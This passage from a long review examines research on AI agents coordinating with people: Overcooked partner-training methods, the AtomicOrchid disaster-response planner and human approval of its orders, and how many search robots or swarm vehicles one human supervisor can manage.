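| Imitation of people | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA, from the maximum entropy population | 81 | 88 |
| GAMMA, adjusted with human games | 91 | 93 |

The adjusted version of GAMMA did best in both kitchens, but in the harder one its lead over the imitation of people is not statistically significant. Liang and colleagues write that it beat the best earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but the margins calculated from the scores in their table are about 20% and 9%.

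A generative model also can't produce behavior that is missing from its examples. One population in the study never learned to make tomato soup, and the agent that trained with GAMMA partners based on that population didn't learn it either. That agent scored only 35 in the harder kitchen.

GAMMA picks its training partners at random. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, added an adversary that searches the same generative model for partners the agent handles badly. An adversary that simply minimised the score would pick partners who stand still in a corner, and the agent would learn nothing useful from them. Theirs maximises regret instead:

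regret = V(μ, μ) − V(μ, π)

Regret is high only if the partner μ does well with a copy of itself and badly with the agent π, which rules out partners that do badly even with a copy of themselves. In a test with 40 people, the resulting agent scored 38% higher than GAMMA in the harder kitchen, but the two did not differ significantly in Counter Circuit.

Kang and colleagues vary the behaviour of training partners by penalising the partners for entering particular states, such as standing at a certain spot, so they must find another way to do the job. This method raised the cross-play score in the task with four destinations from 77 to 957. In Overcooked tests with 40 people, it had the highest score in all five standard kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery.

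The agents that Liang, Chaudhary and Kang tested with people in Overcooked all played in kitchens from their training, except the agents from one earlier method in Kang and colleagues' comparison. A household robot would have to cope with a new person and a new kitchen at once. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore varied both partners and kitchens during training. Their agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate the partner's next action to some extent.

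With 73 real players, this agent did better on average across two standard kitchens than agents from five earlier methods. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five agents had. It also adjusted to its partner's skill, at least when the partner was another program. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but with a weaker partner it chose a pot that needed only one more onion, to make sure of at least one soup.

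### Do simulated scores predict scores with people?

Tests with simulated partners are a poor guide to how well an agent will score with people. Kang and colleagues found that scores with people were generally lower than scores between agents. Cross-play, which pairs an agent with unfamiliar agents, can also miss a problem completely. In the Cramped Room kitchen, Gessler and colleagues' agents did almost as well with unfamiliar agents as with their own copies, yet McDonald and Gonzalez's agent did much worse with people in a replica of it. Even the cross-play result depends on the training run, since comparable agents in Kang and colleagues' Cramped Room tests scored 253 with their copies and 187 with unfamiliar agents.

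A developer may care less about how well an agent performs than about which agent performs best. The evidence on ranking is more encouraging, because the methods of Kang and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues both came first in cross-play, with imitations of people and with real people.

The order lower in the ranking is less reliable. In Counter Circuit, Kang and colleagues' cross-play scores were 107 for fictitious co-play, 83 for the maximum entropy population and 74 for GAMMA. Liang and colleagues found nearly the reverse order with real people. Fictitious co-play scored 26, the maximum entropy population 76, and GAMMA between 58 and 81, depending on which population it learned from. The two groups trained their own agents and ran different tests, so the comparison is rough. But a developer choosing between these three by cross-play score might well have picked the worst partner for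 people.

Tests with human proxies, which are imitations of people, can also mislead, because an agent trained with one proxy can learn to exploit quirks that the test proxy shares. Liang and colleagues saw this in Counter Circuit. The adjusted version of GAMMA scored 91 with real people, compared with 54 for an agent that had trained with a proxy, but it did no better than that agent when the test partner was a proxy.

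Tests with proxies can also overstate how well an agent will do with people. Chaudhary and colleagues' agent did significantly better than GAMMA in both kitchens when paired with a proxy, but in only one when paired with people. They suggest that both agents were already close to the best possible score in the other kitchen. The proxies are also built from very little data. Zhang and colleagues used five recordings per kitchen, or three in one case.

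Unlike a fixed simulation of a person, real people learn during the test. Liang and colleagues' players improved from round to round, and a person can make up for an unhelpful agent by doing more of the work. This adaptation narrows the gap in scores between good and bad agents, so researchers also ask players how helpful or frustrating each agent was.

Simulation may predict which method works best with people less reliably than these studies suggest. Each group tested its own method, and each method came first or joint first with people. A method that won in simulation and then lost with people would be hard to publish, so published results probably overstate how well the two agree. Rankings from tests with real people can also differ between studies. Earlier papers had found that artificial populations made better training partners than imitations of people, but in Liang and colleagues'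 harder kitchen, training with an imitation worked best of the older methods.

In one case a simulated partner did prepare a robot well for a real one. Igbinedion and Karaman (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, trained a navigation robot to decide when to hand the controls to an expert. During training, a program that computes the shortest path played the expert. The robot alone reached its goal 52% of the time. How much help it requested depended on the penalty for asking:

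| Penalty for asking | Share of moves made by the helper | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 96% |
| Moderate | 30% | 91% |
| High | 13% | 62% |

Igbinedion and Karaman then moved the robot to a detailed simulation of a university building, with a real person as the expert. Alone, the robot succeeded in 1 run out of 14. With the expert making 23% of the moves, it succeeded in 13 out of 14.

This probably worked because of the job the person was given. The expert takes the controls and drives towards a known goal, which a sensible person does in much the same way as a shortest-path program. The expert and the robot never act at the same time, so they need no shared habits. The robot also decides when to ask for help based on its own uncertainty, so it doesn't have to predict what the person will do. In Overcooked, by contrast, a partner can do many reasonable things at any moment.

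The test was easy in other ways, though. It used a single expert, who knew the building well and had only one robot to look after.

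## A disaster-response planner that gave orders to people on foot

AtomicOrchid is an outdoor game about a radiation leak in which a planner tells people where to go and whom to go with, rather than asking them questions, as in the drone hunt, or working beside them, as the program did in Overcooked. An order has an effect only if two people decide to follow it.

*AtomicOrchid* (Fischer, Jiang and Moran, 2012) introduced the game as a way to study how rescue teams coordinate. Researchers in Nottingham, Southampton and elsewhere then added the planner and tried two arrangements. In the on-the-loop trial, the planner sent orders straight to the players while headquarters watched. *Social Implications of Agent-based Planning Support for Human Teams* (Jiang, Fischer and colleagues, 2014) presented the results that May. In the in-the-loop trial, headquarters had to approve each order before it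 went out. *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017) compared the two trials. It was first submitted in March 2016, so both trials are more than ten years old.

### The rules of the game

A session lasts 30 minutes and covers about 400 by 400 metres of university campus, with lawns, buildings and a lake. Eight field players carry phones, two each in the roles of medic, firefighter, soldier and transporter. Virtual targets such as victims, animals and fuel appear on their maps, and two people with the right roles must pick up each target together. For example, a medic and a firefighter must meet where a victim is and carry the victim to a drop-off zone.

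Partnerships are therefore temporary. After the medic and the firefighter deliver their victim, the nearest target may be an animal, which needs a medic and a transporter, and the nearest free transporter may be across the lake.

Meanwhile a virtual radioactive cloud spreads and drifts with a simulated wind. Players lose health in or near the cloud and can "die". Each player's phone shows the radiation only at that player's location, while headquarters sees the whole cloud. The danger is imaginary, but players really do run, get tired and have to find each other, so the game is more realistic than a laboratory experiment but less realistic than an actual rescue.

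### How the planner chose pairs

Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues, in *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response* (2015), model the game as a multi-agent Markov decision process. This is an ordinary Markov decision process in which each action lists what every person does. The state contains the radiation in every square of a grid, each person's health, position and current task, and the status of every target. A person can stay put, move to a neighbouring square or work on a target. The team receives a reward for each delivered target, a penalty if someone's health runs out and a small penalty for effort.

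The value of a policy π in state s is the immediate reward plus the expected value of whatever state comes next:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + Σₛ′ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

With 8 people and 17 targets on a grid of 50 by 55 squares, there are more than 2 × 10⁴⁰⁰ states, so the planner can't calculate the best policy exactly. It looks only at states the team could reach from the current one and splits the problem into steps:

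1. List every pair with the right roles for each remaining target.
2. Estimate what each pair is worth by simulating the rescue many times, including how the game might continue afterwards.
3. Choose the set of pairs with the highest total value.
4. Find each person a route that limits exposure to radiation.

Step 3 is an optimisation problem. If v(j, k) is the estimated value of sending pair k to target j, and x(j, k) is 1 if the planner sends that pair and 0 if it doesn't, the planner maximises

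Σ x(j, k) × v(j, k)

under two conditions: nobody belongs to two chosen pairs, and no target gets more than one pair.

The human model allows for people who are slow, tired or hurt. But to keep the simulations in step 2 simple, Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues assumed that nobody would refuse an order. If a player did refuse, the planner ruled out sending that player to that target and calculated a new plan. In the on-the-loop trial, this exclusion lasted a minute.

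### Results in simulation and against a team without the planner

Before the trials, Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues compared the planner with two simpler methods in simulation. One also assigned pairs but planned only as far as the next target. In the other, each simulated responder went to the nearest suitable target without coordinating.

| Method | Targets rescued | Responders alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
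| Planner | 71% | 100% |
| Pairs without looking ahead | 65% | 25% |
| Nearest suitable target | 41% | 0% |

Looking ahead saved few extra targets but kept everyone alive.

With real players, a team without the planner rescued 8 of 16 targets, while two teams with it rescued 12 and 11. Players' average health at the end was 40 out of 100 without the planner, and 91 and 72 with it. In the session without the planner, headquarters sent 43 messages about who should do what, and only 2 led to a rescue. The players arranged the other 6 rescues among themselves. Headquarters staff said afterwards that they had too much to keep track of.

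This looks like augmentation, but it rests on a single session without the planner, and a different eight players might have done better.

The two teams with the planner rescued 23 of 32 targets between them, or 71.8%, and nobody died. That is almost exactly the share rescued in simulation, though the match may be luck, since the simulated game had a slightly different set-up. The planner looks much worse in the record of individual orders than in the final score.

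### Orders sent straight to the players

The two sessions with the planner made up the on-the-loop trial, whose 16 field players were mostly students. Each order appeared on two phones and showed the partner's initials, the target's number and a rough direction. Each player could accept or reject it. Headquarters could see the orders and send text messages to everyone, but had no button for changing or blocking an order.

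The planner sent 51 orders. Both partners accepted 24 and players rejected 11. For the remaining 16, one or both partners never answered. Players sometimes followed an order without pressing "accept", so Jiang and colleagues also counted what people actually did:

| What the order required | Orders | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with the same partner | 23 | 21 (91%) |
| Form a new pair after finishing a task | 10 | 5 (50%) |
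| Interrupt a task already under way | 18 | 4 (22%) |
| All orders | 51 | 30 (59%) |

Distance mattered at least as much. Seventeen orders required a player to join someone far away, and players followed only one. Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues calculated that the two partners were on average 12 metres apart when they accepted an order and 86 metres apart when they rejected one.

These explanations overlap, because an order that interrupts a task often also sends someone across the campus. The 17 distant orders are presumably all among the 28 that formed a new pair or interrupted a task, since current partners are already together. If so, players followed 8 of the other 11 orders. The numbers are small, but this hints that people were fairly willing to change partners when the new one was nearby.

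### The social cost of changing partners

When the planner switched a player to a new partner, its calculations accounted only for the walk. *Social Implications* reports that players also had to find someone they knew only by initials, who was often out of sight, and leave a companion without seeming rude. They also lost time arguing about whether to go. Jiang and colleagues call these difficulties the social cost of re-forming teams.

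One player, LT, received an order to join NW, who was out of sight. LT read the target number aloud, but the others were busy planning and took no notice. LT paced back and forth beside the group and set off only when somebody pointed out a message from NW asking where LT was. When they met two minutes later, the planner had already given NW another task.

Another player, AW, received five orders in two minutes, pairing AW with HB, KD, HB again, YF and then LC. At the third order AW laughed and turned back, but KD suggested they reject the order and carry on. At the fourth, KD asked, "Do they know we are already on the task?" The fifth came six seconds later. AW left to find LC, and KD, who now had no order, went along anyway.

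Changing partners sometimes went smoothly. Earlier in the same episode, AW and HB had been walking for only 17 seconds when both received new orders. They turned around together and found their new partners at the drop-off zone. Trouble was more likely when only one member of a pair received a new order, so Jiang and colleagues recommend reassigning both at once and avoiding interruptions.

Each time a player rejected an order, the planner calculated a new plan for everybody, which could interrupt pairs on the other side of the campus and give them a reason to reject their own new orders. Jiang and colleagues count 6 rejections among the 25 events that triggered a new plan. Players didn't seem to know that a rejection affected other pairs. Some thought that rejecting an order would restore the previous one, and others thought it would get them a new partner for the same target. Jiang and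 colleagues suggest showing players what a rejection does to the rest of the team.

People sometimes had good reasons to depart from the planner's instructions. In one case the planner underestimated how fast players could run and ruled out a target as unreachable, but headquarters sent players there anyway and they rescued it. Players also had good reason to stay together, because they did much of their planning by talking face to face. *Supporting team coordination on the ground* (2014), which studied the game without a planner, had already highlighted the importance of this local coordination.

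Headquarters could do little to help. It sent 16 messages about who should do which task, and players acted on only 5. Headquarters was nominally on the loop, but it could intervene only by sending messages that busy players might not read. The trial therefore provides little evidence about an on-the-loop arrangement with a working override button.

### Preparing for refusals

One response is to improve how the planner models people. *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response* (Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2015) adds refusals to the Markov decision process. For each order and situation, its rejection model gives the probability of every combination of refusals, such as the medic refusing while everyone else accepts. Each person can refuse up to three times before the planner stops offering alternatives, and each refusal carries a penalty, C.

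In simplified form, the value of an order is then

P(accepted) × V(accepted) + P(refused) × (V(next offer) − C)

Suppose that sending a medic to a distant partner is worth 10 points, but the medic will agree only 20% of the time. Staying with the current partner is worth 8 points, and the medic will agree 90% of the time. A refusal loses 1 point and leaves a best remaining offer worth 6, for a net of 5. The expected value is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 for the distant partner and 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7 for the current one. A planner that ignores refusals picks the distant partner because 10 is more than 8, while one that accounts for them keeps the pair together because 7.7 is more than 6.

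The difficulty is the number of possibilities. By Wu and colleagues' count, allowing eight people three refusals each multiplies the number of states by 3⁸, or 6,561. An ordinary search wastes most of its time on long chains of refusals in which nobody rescues anything. Their method therefore makes two passes:

1. The planner works out a good plan as if everyone will obey. This produces a tree of possible orders and their results.
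2. It goes back through the tree from the end to the beginning. At each order it adds branches for the people who might refuse and looks for something else to offer them. It then lowers the value of orders that people are likely to refuse.

The planner ends up with orders that people are more likely to accept, and with an alternative ready if they don't.

In simulations with a maximum score of 170, the two-pass method scored at least 28 points more than a planner that just recalculated after each refusal. With 200 simulated games per decision, it also beat a search that handled refusals in a single pass by about 52 points. Because the simulated people's preferences were random, these results show that the search is efficient but not that the model describes people well.

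For a test with real players, Wu and colleagues trained the rejection model on data from earlier trials, in which people had refused orders that split teams or paired them with distant partners. They ran one session with each planner, and the planner again sent its orders directly. Players rejected eight orders from the planner that recalculated and none from the two-pass planner. The team with the recalculating planner finished 75% of the tasks in 19 minutes, and the team with the two-pass planner finished 80% in 17 minutes.

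A gap of five percentage points is about one target, and with a single session each, the faster team may just have been better. The drop from eight rejections to none is more striking, and is what one would expect from a planner that tends to keep existing pairs together.

### Headquarters edits, keeps and approves

The in-the-loop trial gave headquarters the power to stop a bad order. The planner now produced a plan only when headquarters requested one, and it held the proposed orders on a screen for headquarters to approve or to change by dragging in different people or targets. Headquarters could also cancel an order already under way, or tick a "keep" box to preserve a particular pair in the next plan. Players could still reject an order, but this now counted as a request to headquarters, which made the final decision.

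The planner proposed 45 orders in two sessions, and headquarters approved 34 of them unchanged. Headquarters also created 5 orders of its own, so players received 39. They accepted 30, rejected 1 and left 8 without a full response.

The "keep" box prevented the kind of interruption that had annoyed players before. In one case, a pair was already walking to a target, but one of them had not pressed "accept", so the planner treated both as free and proposed a different target. An operator noticed the mistake, ticked the box and requested a new plan, and the pair carried on without knowing about the mistake.

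Another edit went badly wrong. At the start of a session, the operator looked at four proposed orders, called the plan "stupid" and replaced three of the targets with ones close to the radioactive cloud. "I think we should get the far ones first," the operator told a colleague. This made some sense, because the cloud would soon cover those targets. But headquarters later had to cancel two of the orders, and only one of the three edited orders succeeded. Two players "died" trying to rescue a target from the cloud, whereas nobody had died in the on-the-loop sessions.

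The operator could see the cloud but not why the planner avoided those targets. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the planner simulate an edited plan and warn of likely problems before anyone approves it. The operator, who may have information that the planner lacks, would still make the decision.

Operators also made the opposite mistake. They sometimes approved a plan quickly and without discussion, which split up pairs unnecessarily. Fischer and colleagues connect this to automation bias, although they don't report how often it happened.

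An operator may approve a plan quickly because they have already made the decision. In one session, the two people at headquarters agreed on a pair's next target while the pair was still carrying the previous one. When the planner proposed the same target more than a minute later, the operator approved it within two seconds. The response time alone would make this approval look careless.

### Better figures per order, but not clearly more rescues

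Fischer and colleagues report large improvements in how players responded to orders, but the share of targets rescued hardly changed:

| | On the loop | In the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Orders sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |
| Share of targets rescued | 71.8% | 70% |

(They give the completion rate on the loop as 42%, but 21 out of 51 is closer to 41%.)

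An order that a pair ignores counts as a failure, but the target stays on the map and the planner can send someone else. The on-the-loop planner sent 51 orders for 32 targets, so many orders were bound to fail even if the teams rescued every target. The in-the-loop trial had 39 orders for 40 targets. If the on-the-loop planner had also sent only 39 orders and players had still completed 21, the completion rate would have been 54% without any more rescues.

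The different number of targets also makes the last row of the table hard to interpret. The in-the-loop teams rescued 28 targets and the on-the-loop teams 23, but the in-the-loop teams seem to have had 20 targets per session and the others 16. When there are more targets in the same area, the next one is usually closer. A later paper by the same group gives 20 targets for every session, which doesn't fit the reported 71.8%. Whichever count is right, these figures can't show whether approval by headquarters led to more rescues.

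Nor is it clear that approval caused the higher acceptance rate, because several other things changed between the trials. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge the new interfaces and the different players. Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues (2016), in *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives*, reveal further differences:

- The on-the-loop trial used the planner that recalculated after each refusal, and the in-the-loop trial used the two-pass planner. In Wu and colleagues' test, that planner had no rejections even without anyone at headquarters approving its orders.
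- The new phone app showed the current order on the map, so players could see more easily where to go and whom to meet.
- If a player tried to reject an order, the app first showed the deadline and asked whether they were sure. Its designers added this step to discourage rejections.

The last change makes the acceptance rate especially hard to interpret, because a warning may make people press "accept" without making them any more willing to go. Players in the first trial followed 59% of the orders but formally accepted only 47%, so part of the rise in acceptance to 77% could reflect more button presses. Completion is a better measure, but it could have improved because of the new planner or the clearer map.

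There is also less data than the number of orders suggests. Fischer and colleagues report that the differences in acceptance and completion are statistically significant (p = 0.003 for both), but their test treats every order as independent, even though the same eight people received all the orders in a session. One pair in the on-the-loop trial decided to ignore the planner altogether after an interruption, and that decision could affect several orders.

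A more cautious comparison would count sessions, and there were two of each kind. If the arrangement made no difference, both in-the-loop sessions would still do better than both on-the-loop sessions one time in six by chance. Fischer and colleagues present their statistics as a supplement to the video analysis and warn against generalising too far.

The videos are the better evidence. They show an operator preventing a pointless interruption, so approval plausibly helped in that respect. They also show an operator sending people into the cloud. An operator who can correct the planner's mistakes can also override its good decisions, and we can't tell from the trials which effect was larger.

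### From a game to a wider rescue system

In their 2016 paper, Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues made the planner part of a larger system called HAC-ER. AtomicOrchid's planner had the targets' exact locations. In HAC-ER, software first uses public reports to estimate where people need help. Operators then check these places with drones, and the planner assigns responders to the confirmed targets.

This adds a new way to fail, because an order can be based on a report that turns out to be false. HAC-ER therefore records which reports and decisions led to each order. If someone corrects a report, the software finds every order that depends on it and alerts the commander who approved them. In tests, the alert arrived in less than a minute.

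Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues evaluated the whole HAC-ER system with focus groups of disaster experts, academics and volunteers, who followed a presentation based on the 2010 Haiti earthquake. Participants pointed out that earthquake response usually takes days rather than hours, and that organisations must first agree on what information to share. A plan that changes every few minutes would suit a fast-moving cloud better than most earthquake response. HAC-ER's software for mapping emergencies was used after the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, but its planner was not.

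In an earlier paper, Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues proposed testing the planner with professional responders at a multinational exercise, but most participants in the field trials reported in the 2016 paper were still students. Professionals might behave differently. Soldiers and firefighters may have training in following orders, as Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues note, while medics and transport workers often don't. Crews who have worked together for years might be even less willing than students to leave a partner halfway through a job.

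## Teams of search robots with one human supervisor

Unlike the players in AtomicOrchid, robots don't argue about orders, but they fall over, get stuck in doorways and mistake rocks for people. Each problem takes up the supervisor's time.

The Subterranean Challenge, a three-year robotics competition that ended in September 2021, deliberately made that time scarce. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, organised it. Teams sent robots into tunnels, underground buildings and caves for which they had no maps. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) explains that only one member of each team could manage the robots once the robots were on the course. In the final, four others could prepare the robots but could not control them or see their data.

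The robots looked for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins representing survivors. A team scored a point if it named an object correctly and placed it within 5 metres of its true position. The final had 40 objects and allowed 45 reports, so the supervisor had to check the robots' detections before reporting them.

### How many robots one person can look after

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise without loss of performance. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, describe a way of estimating it that Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, IT, is how long the supervisor needs to set it going again. Each robot therefore takes IT minutes of attention out of every NT + IT minutes, and

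fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is 10 / 1 = 10. The supervisor spends a minute on each of ten robots and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

This leaves no time for switching between robots. A supervisor who turns to another robot has to work out where it is and what it was doing. If that takes 30 seconds, each visit takes 1.5 minutes, and fan-out drops to (9 + 1.5) / 1.5 = 7.

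Two robots may also get stuck at once, and then one has to wait. The table shows how much this matters if robots work for an average of nine minutes and then need an average of one minute of help. Both times are assumed to vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, which is a common assumption in queueing theory. Switching adds an average of 30 seconds to a visit.

| Robots | Requests for help | Switching time | Average wait | Robots working, on average |
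|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Evenly spaced | None | None | 9.0 |
| 10 | Random | None | 2.0 minutes | 7.5 |
| 10 | Random | 30 seconds | 5.2 minutes | 5.7 |
| 5 | Random | 30 seconds | 1.2 minutes | 3.8 |

When robots need help at random times and the supervisor has to switch between them, going from five robots to ten adds only about two working robots and about three that are standing still or getting help. Remote staff who help a fleet of robotaxis face a similar queue of requests.

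The number of robots one person can supervise, called the fan-out, depends on the task, the interface and how the robots behave. Taranta and colleagues cite work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) cites another study in which even experienced operators had trouble with three drones.

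The supervisor's workload can also depend on recent changes in the number of robots. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their mental workload. They tended to rate their workload higher after a small drop in the number of drones than after no change, although their accuracy hardly changed. When the swarm grew by eight or more drones at once, accuracy fell. The task was much simpler than a rescue, and software could usually flag a missing drone, but real swarms also change size as robots break down or rejoin.

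### What teams changed before the final

A team can raise its fan-out by making robots more independent, shortening each interaction or making it easier to switch between robots. Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, worked on all three. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) compares the system the team used in the Urban Circuit, an early round in February 2020, with the one it used in the final.

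In the Urban Circuit, the supervisor used two computers, one for the robots' status and another for a 3D map. For the final, the team put the status and the map on one screen, with a layout borrowed from strategy games. Clicking a robot's status card moved the map to that robot, and a card flashed red if its robot fell over or ran low on battery.

Checking a possible find had taken about 90 seconds, because the supervisor had to look at images, compare the location in a separate program and type in any corrected coordinates. In the new interface, the supervisor could drag the object to the right place and use keyboard shortcuts, which cut the time to a target of 15 seconds. The team then made the detectors less strict, because the supervisor could check nearly six times as many possible finds in the same total time.

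CoSTAR also wrote Copilot, a planner for the tasks of preparing and launching robots. A team of four robots required about 60 of these tasks. The first version showed the supervisor what to do next, but a person still had to start most tasks and confirm that they were finished. The supervisor no longer had to remember the tasks but had to interact with the system more. Full-mission simulations could not run with more than three robots. On real robots, loose cables and sensors that failed to start disrupted the timing, and the task list became unwieldy as the team grew.

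The improved Copilot did many of the tasks itself and asked for confirmation at important points, such as before a robot entered the course. In the Urban Circuit, launching each robot had taken more than five and a half minutes. In the first preliminary run of the final event, CoSTAR launched all six robots in 5 minutes and 31 seconds.

The improvement can't be attributed entirely to the new interface, because the robots, the courses and the team's experience changed too. The new interface also didn't show which areas the robots had judged risky, so the supervisor had to reopen the old map program during the prize run to see them.

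Other teams also tried to limit how much information reached the supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021) describes how Team MARBLE's software merged reports of similar objects in nearly the same place. The supervisor mostly gave robots general commands, such as to go to a point, return home or drop a radio relay. A robot that explores well can create as much work as one that gets stuck, because someone has to check everything it finds.

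### Sixteen missions, with and without steering

Team CSIRO Data61, which tied for the top score in the final but lost on a tie-break, later tested what its supervisors contributed. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports on 16 missions lasting ten hours in total. In four of them, hour-long cave runs that were analysed afterwards, operators drove robots by hand for only 3.6% of the time, which raised the question of whether the robots needed operators at all.

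The other 12 missions were a controlled experiment at a test site in Brisbane, with three course layouts and 16 objects on each. Two expert operators, each with about 100 previous runs, supervised three or four robots for half an hour. They then repeated the same course without being allowed to steer.

The robots working "alone" chose their own routes. In both conditions, the operator checked the robots' detections and submitted the finds, because the detectors gave too many false alarms. The experiment therefore measures the value of having the operator steer the robots, and can't show how they would do without an operator.

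| | With steering | Without steering |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Total distance travelled | 9.5 km | 8.3 km |
| Total ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time from detection to review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to submission | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

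With steering, the robots travelled about 14% further and covered 11% more ground. (Robinson and colleagues give 12.7% and 10.6%, apparently because they divide by the average of the two conditions.) The two conditions differed by only one safety event, which is too few to show that steering made the robots safer. Safety staff also walked behind the robots and could stop them, and one operator reported worrying less because of this.

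The scores of individual runs are more revealing:

| Course and operator | Found with steering | Found without steering |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |

(The last column adds up to 79. The reported total of 81 seems to include two objects that the operator confirmed after time had run out.)

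Steering made no difference to the score in three of the six pairs, and seven of the 11 extra objects found with steering came from one pair. In that pair, the robots without steering got stuck around a narrow gap that the operator had helped them through in the earlier run. Yet when the other operator left the robots alone on the same course, they found 14 objects, so luck can evidently matter as much as steering. Even if steering had no effect, there would be a one-in-eight chance of it coming out ahead in all three pairs that differed.

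Most plausibly, a supervisor adds little on an easy run and a lot when robots get stuck. A supervisor can still be well worth having, because nobody knows beforehand which runs will go wrong.

### When operators stepped in, and what it cost

When the operator was allowed to steer, the robots spent 12% of mission time in full autonomy and 70% in "directed autonomy", in which they moved by themselves but the operator gave them tasks or marked areas to search first. Driving by joystick took a small share of the time, 1.25% of mission time by one of Robinson and colleagues' measures and an average of two minutes per half-hour run by another.

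In interviews, operators said they stepped in to send robots to branches of the course that the software had overlooked, guide them through narrow passages and keep them away from ground where they might fall. Outdoors, the software sometimes kept exploring large open spaces while part of the course remained unsearched. Operators also matched robots to terrain, for example by sending a walking robot into a tunnel with many side branches.

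Operators also commonly took over to save time, because the planner drove cautiously and an operator with a good radio link could go faster. But one operator said that once you grab the joystick, "you can't do anything else". Another admitted to stepping in more often on a day when robot troubles had put them in a bad mood.

Steering probably also causes some of the delay in handling finds. In one steered run, a robot detected the mannequin survivor after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the report until almost 11 minutes into the run and submitted it at 13:50. When the same operator was not allowed to steer, a robot detected the mannequin later, at 4:19, but the operator submitted the report at 7:44. In a real rescue, reporting a survivor six minutes sooner could matter more than finding a few extra ropes and helmets.

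The order of the runs may exaggerate this difference. Operators always did the steered run first, so in the later run they were checking objects they had already seen. They also weren't told to submit finds as fast as possible. Even so, they rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they could steer.

After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they would interfere less in future. One remembered an earlier cave run in which operators who didn't trust the software took over and rolled robots over, damaging them. On the final course, the unsteered robots detected all 16 objects about four minutes sooner than the steered team. But the operators complained that they couldn't always tell what a robot was trying to do. Someone who can't tell whether a robot is stuck or slow will sometimes rescue it unnecessarily or leave it stuck too long.

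### More than a hundred vehicles under one commander

One of the CSIRO operators put the limit for a half-hour run at four robots. In November 2021, one person directed 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, at the final exercise of another DARPA programme, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET). OFFSET tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns on US military bases. Taranta and colleagues built the system that person used.

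A separate OFFSET team, CCAST, planned for at least 250 vehicles but ended up with 183, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). Based on CCAST's missions at the same exercise, Adams, Hamell and Walker conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 heterogeneous robots (*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023).

Both systems let the commander give a single order to a group of vehicles. In CCAST, the commander wore a virtual-reality headset, picked a building from a model of the town and ordered the swarm to survey it. Software then chose nearby drones with suitable cameras, and each drone planned its own route. If a drone's battery ran low, another could take over automatically.

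Prepared plans saved more time. Before a mission, the CCAST team wrote a plan with several phases and tested it in simulation. During the mission, the commander could start the whole plan or one part of it. In an Oregon State University account of the exercises, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who chooses a play and makes small adjustments.

Group orders increase fan-out. If a one-minute order keeps 15 robots busy for nine minutes, a supervisor who can manage ten such groups directs 150 robots. This works only if individual robots seldom need help. OFFSET's designers therefore automated the response to many routine problems. For example, a drone that a mock enemy had disabled flew back to the launch area by itself. The mission could also continue after losing a few of its many cheap vehicles, whereas a team with four robots can't easily spare one.

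An algorithm estimated the CCAST commanders' workload from recorded measurements and a model of how much they had to look at. It classed them as overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates. Adams says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that overload was frequent but lasted only a few minutes at a time. According to ZME Science, overload often came when the commander had to invent a new tactic or reassign vehicles, and depended less on the number of vehicles. That fits the formula, because making a new plan takes much longer than starting a prepared one.

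The missions show that one person can direct a swarm of this size, but they don't establish a fan-out of 100. CCAST's data came from two trained commanders, with no comparison against a smaller swarm or a second commander. The task was also easier than the Subterranean Challenge in important ways, because CCAST had a 3D map of the town and the objects to find carried printed markers that cameras could read easily.

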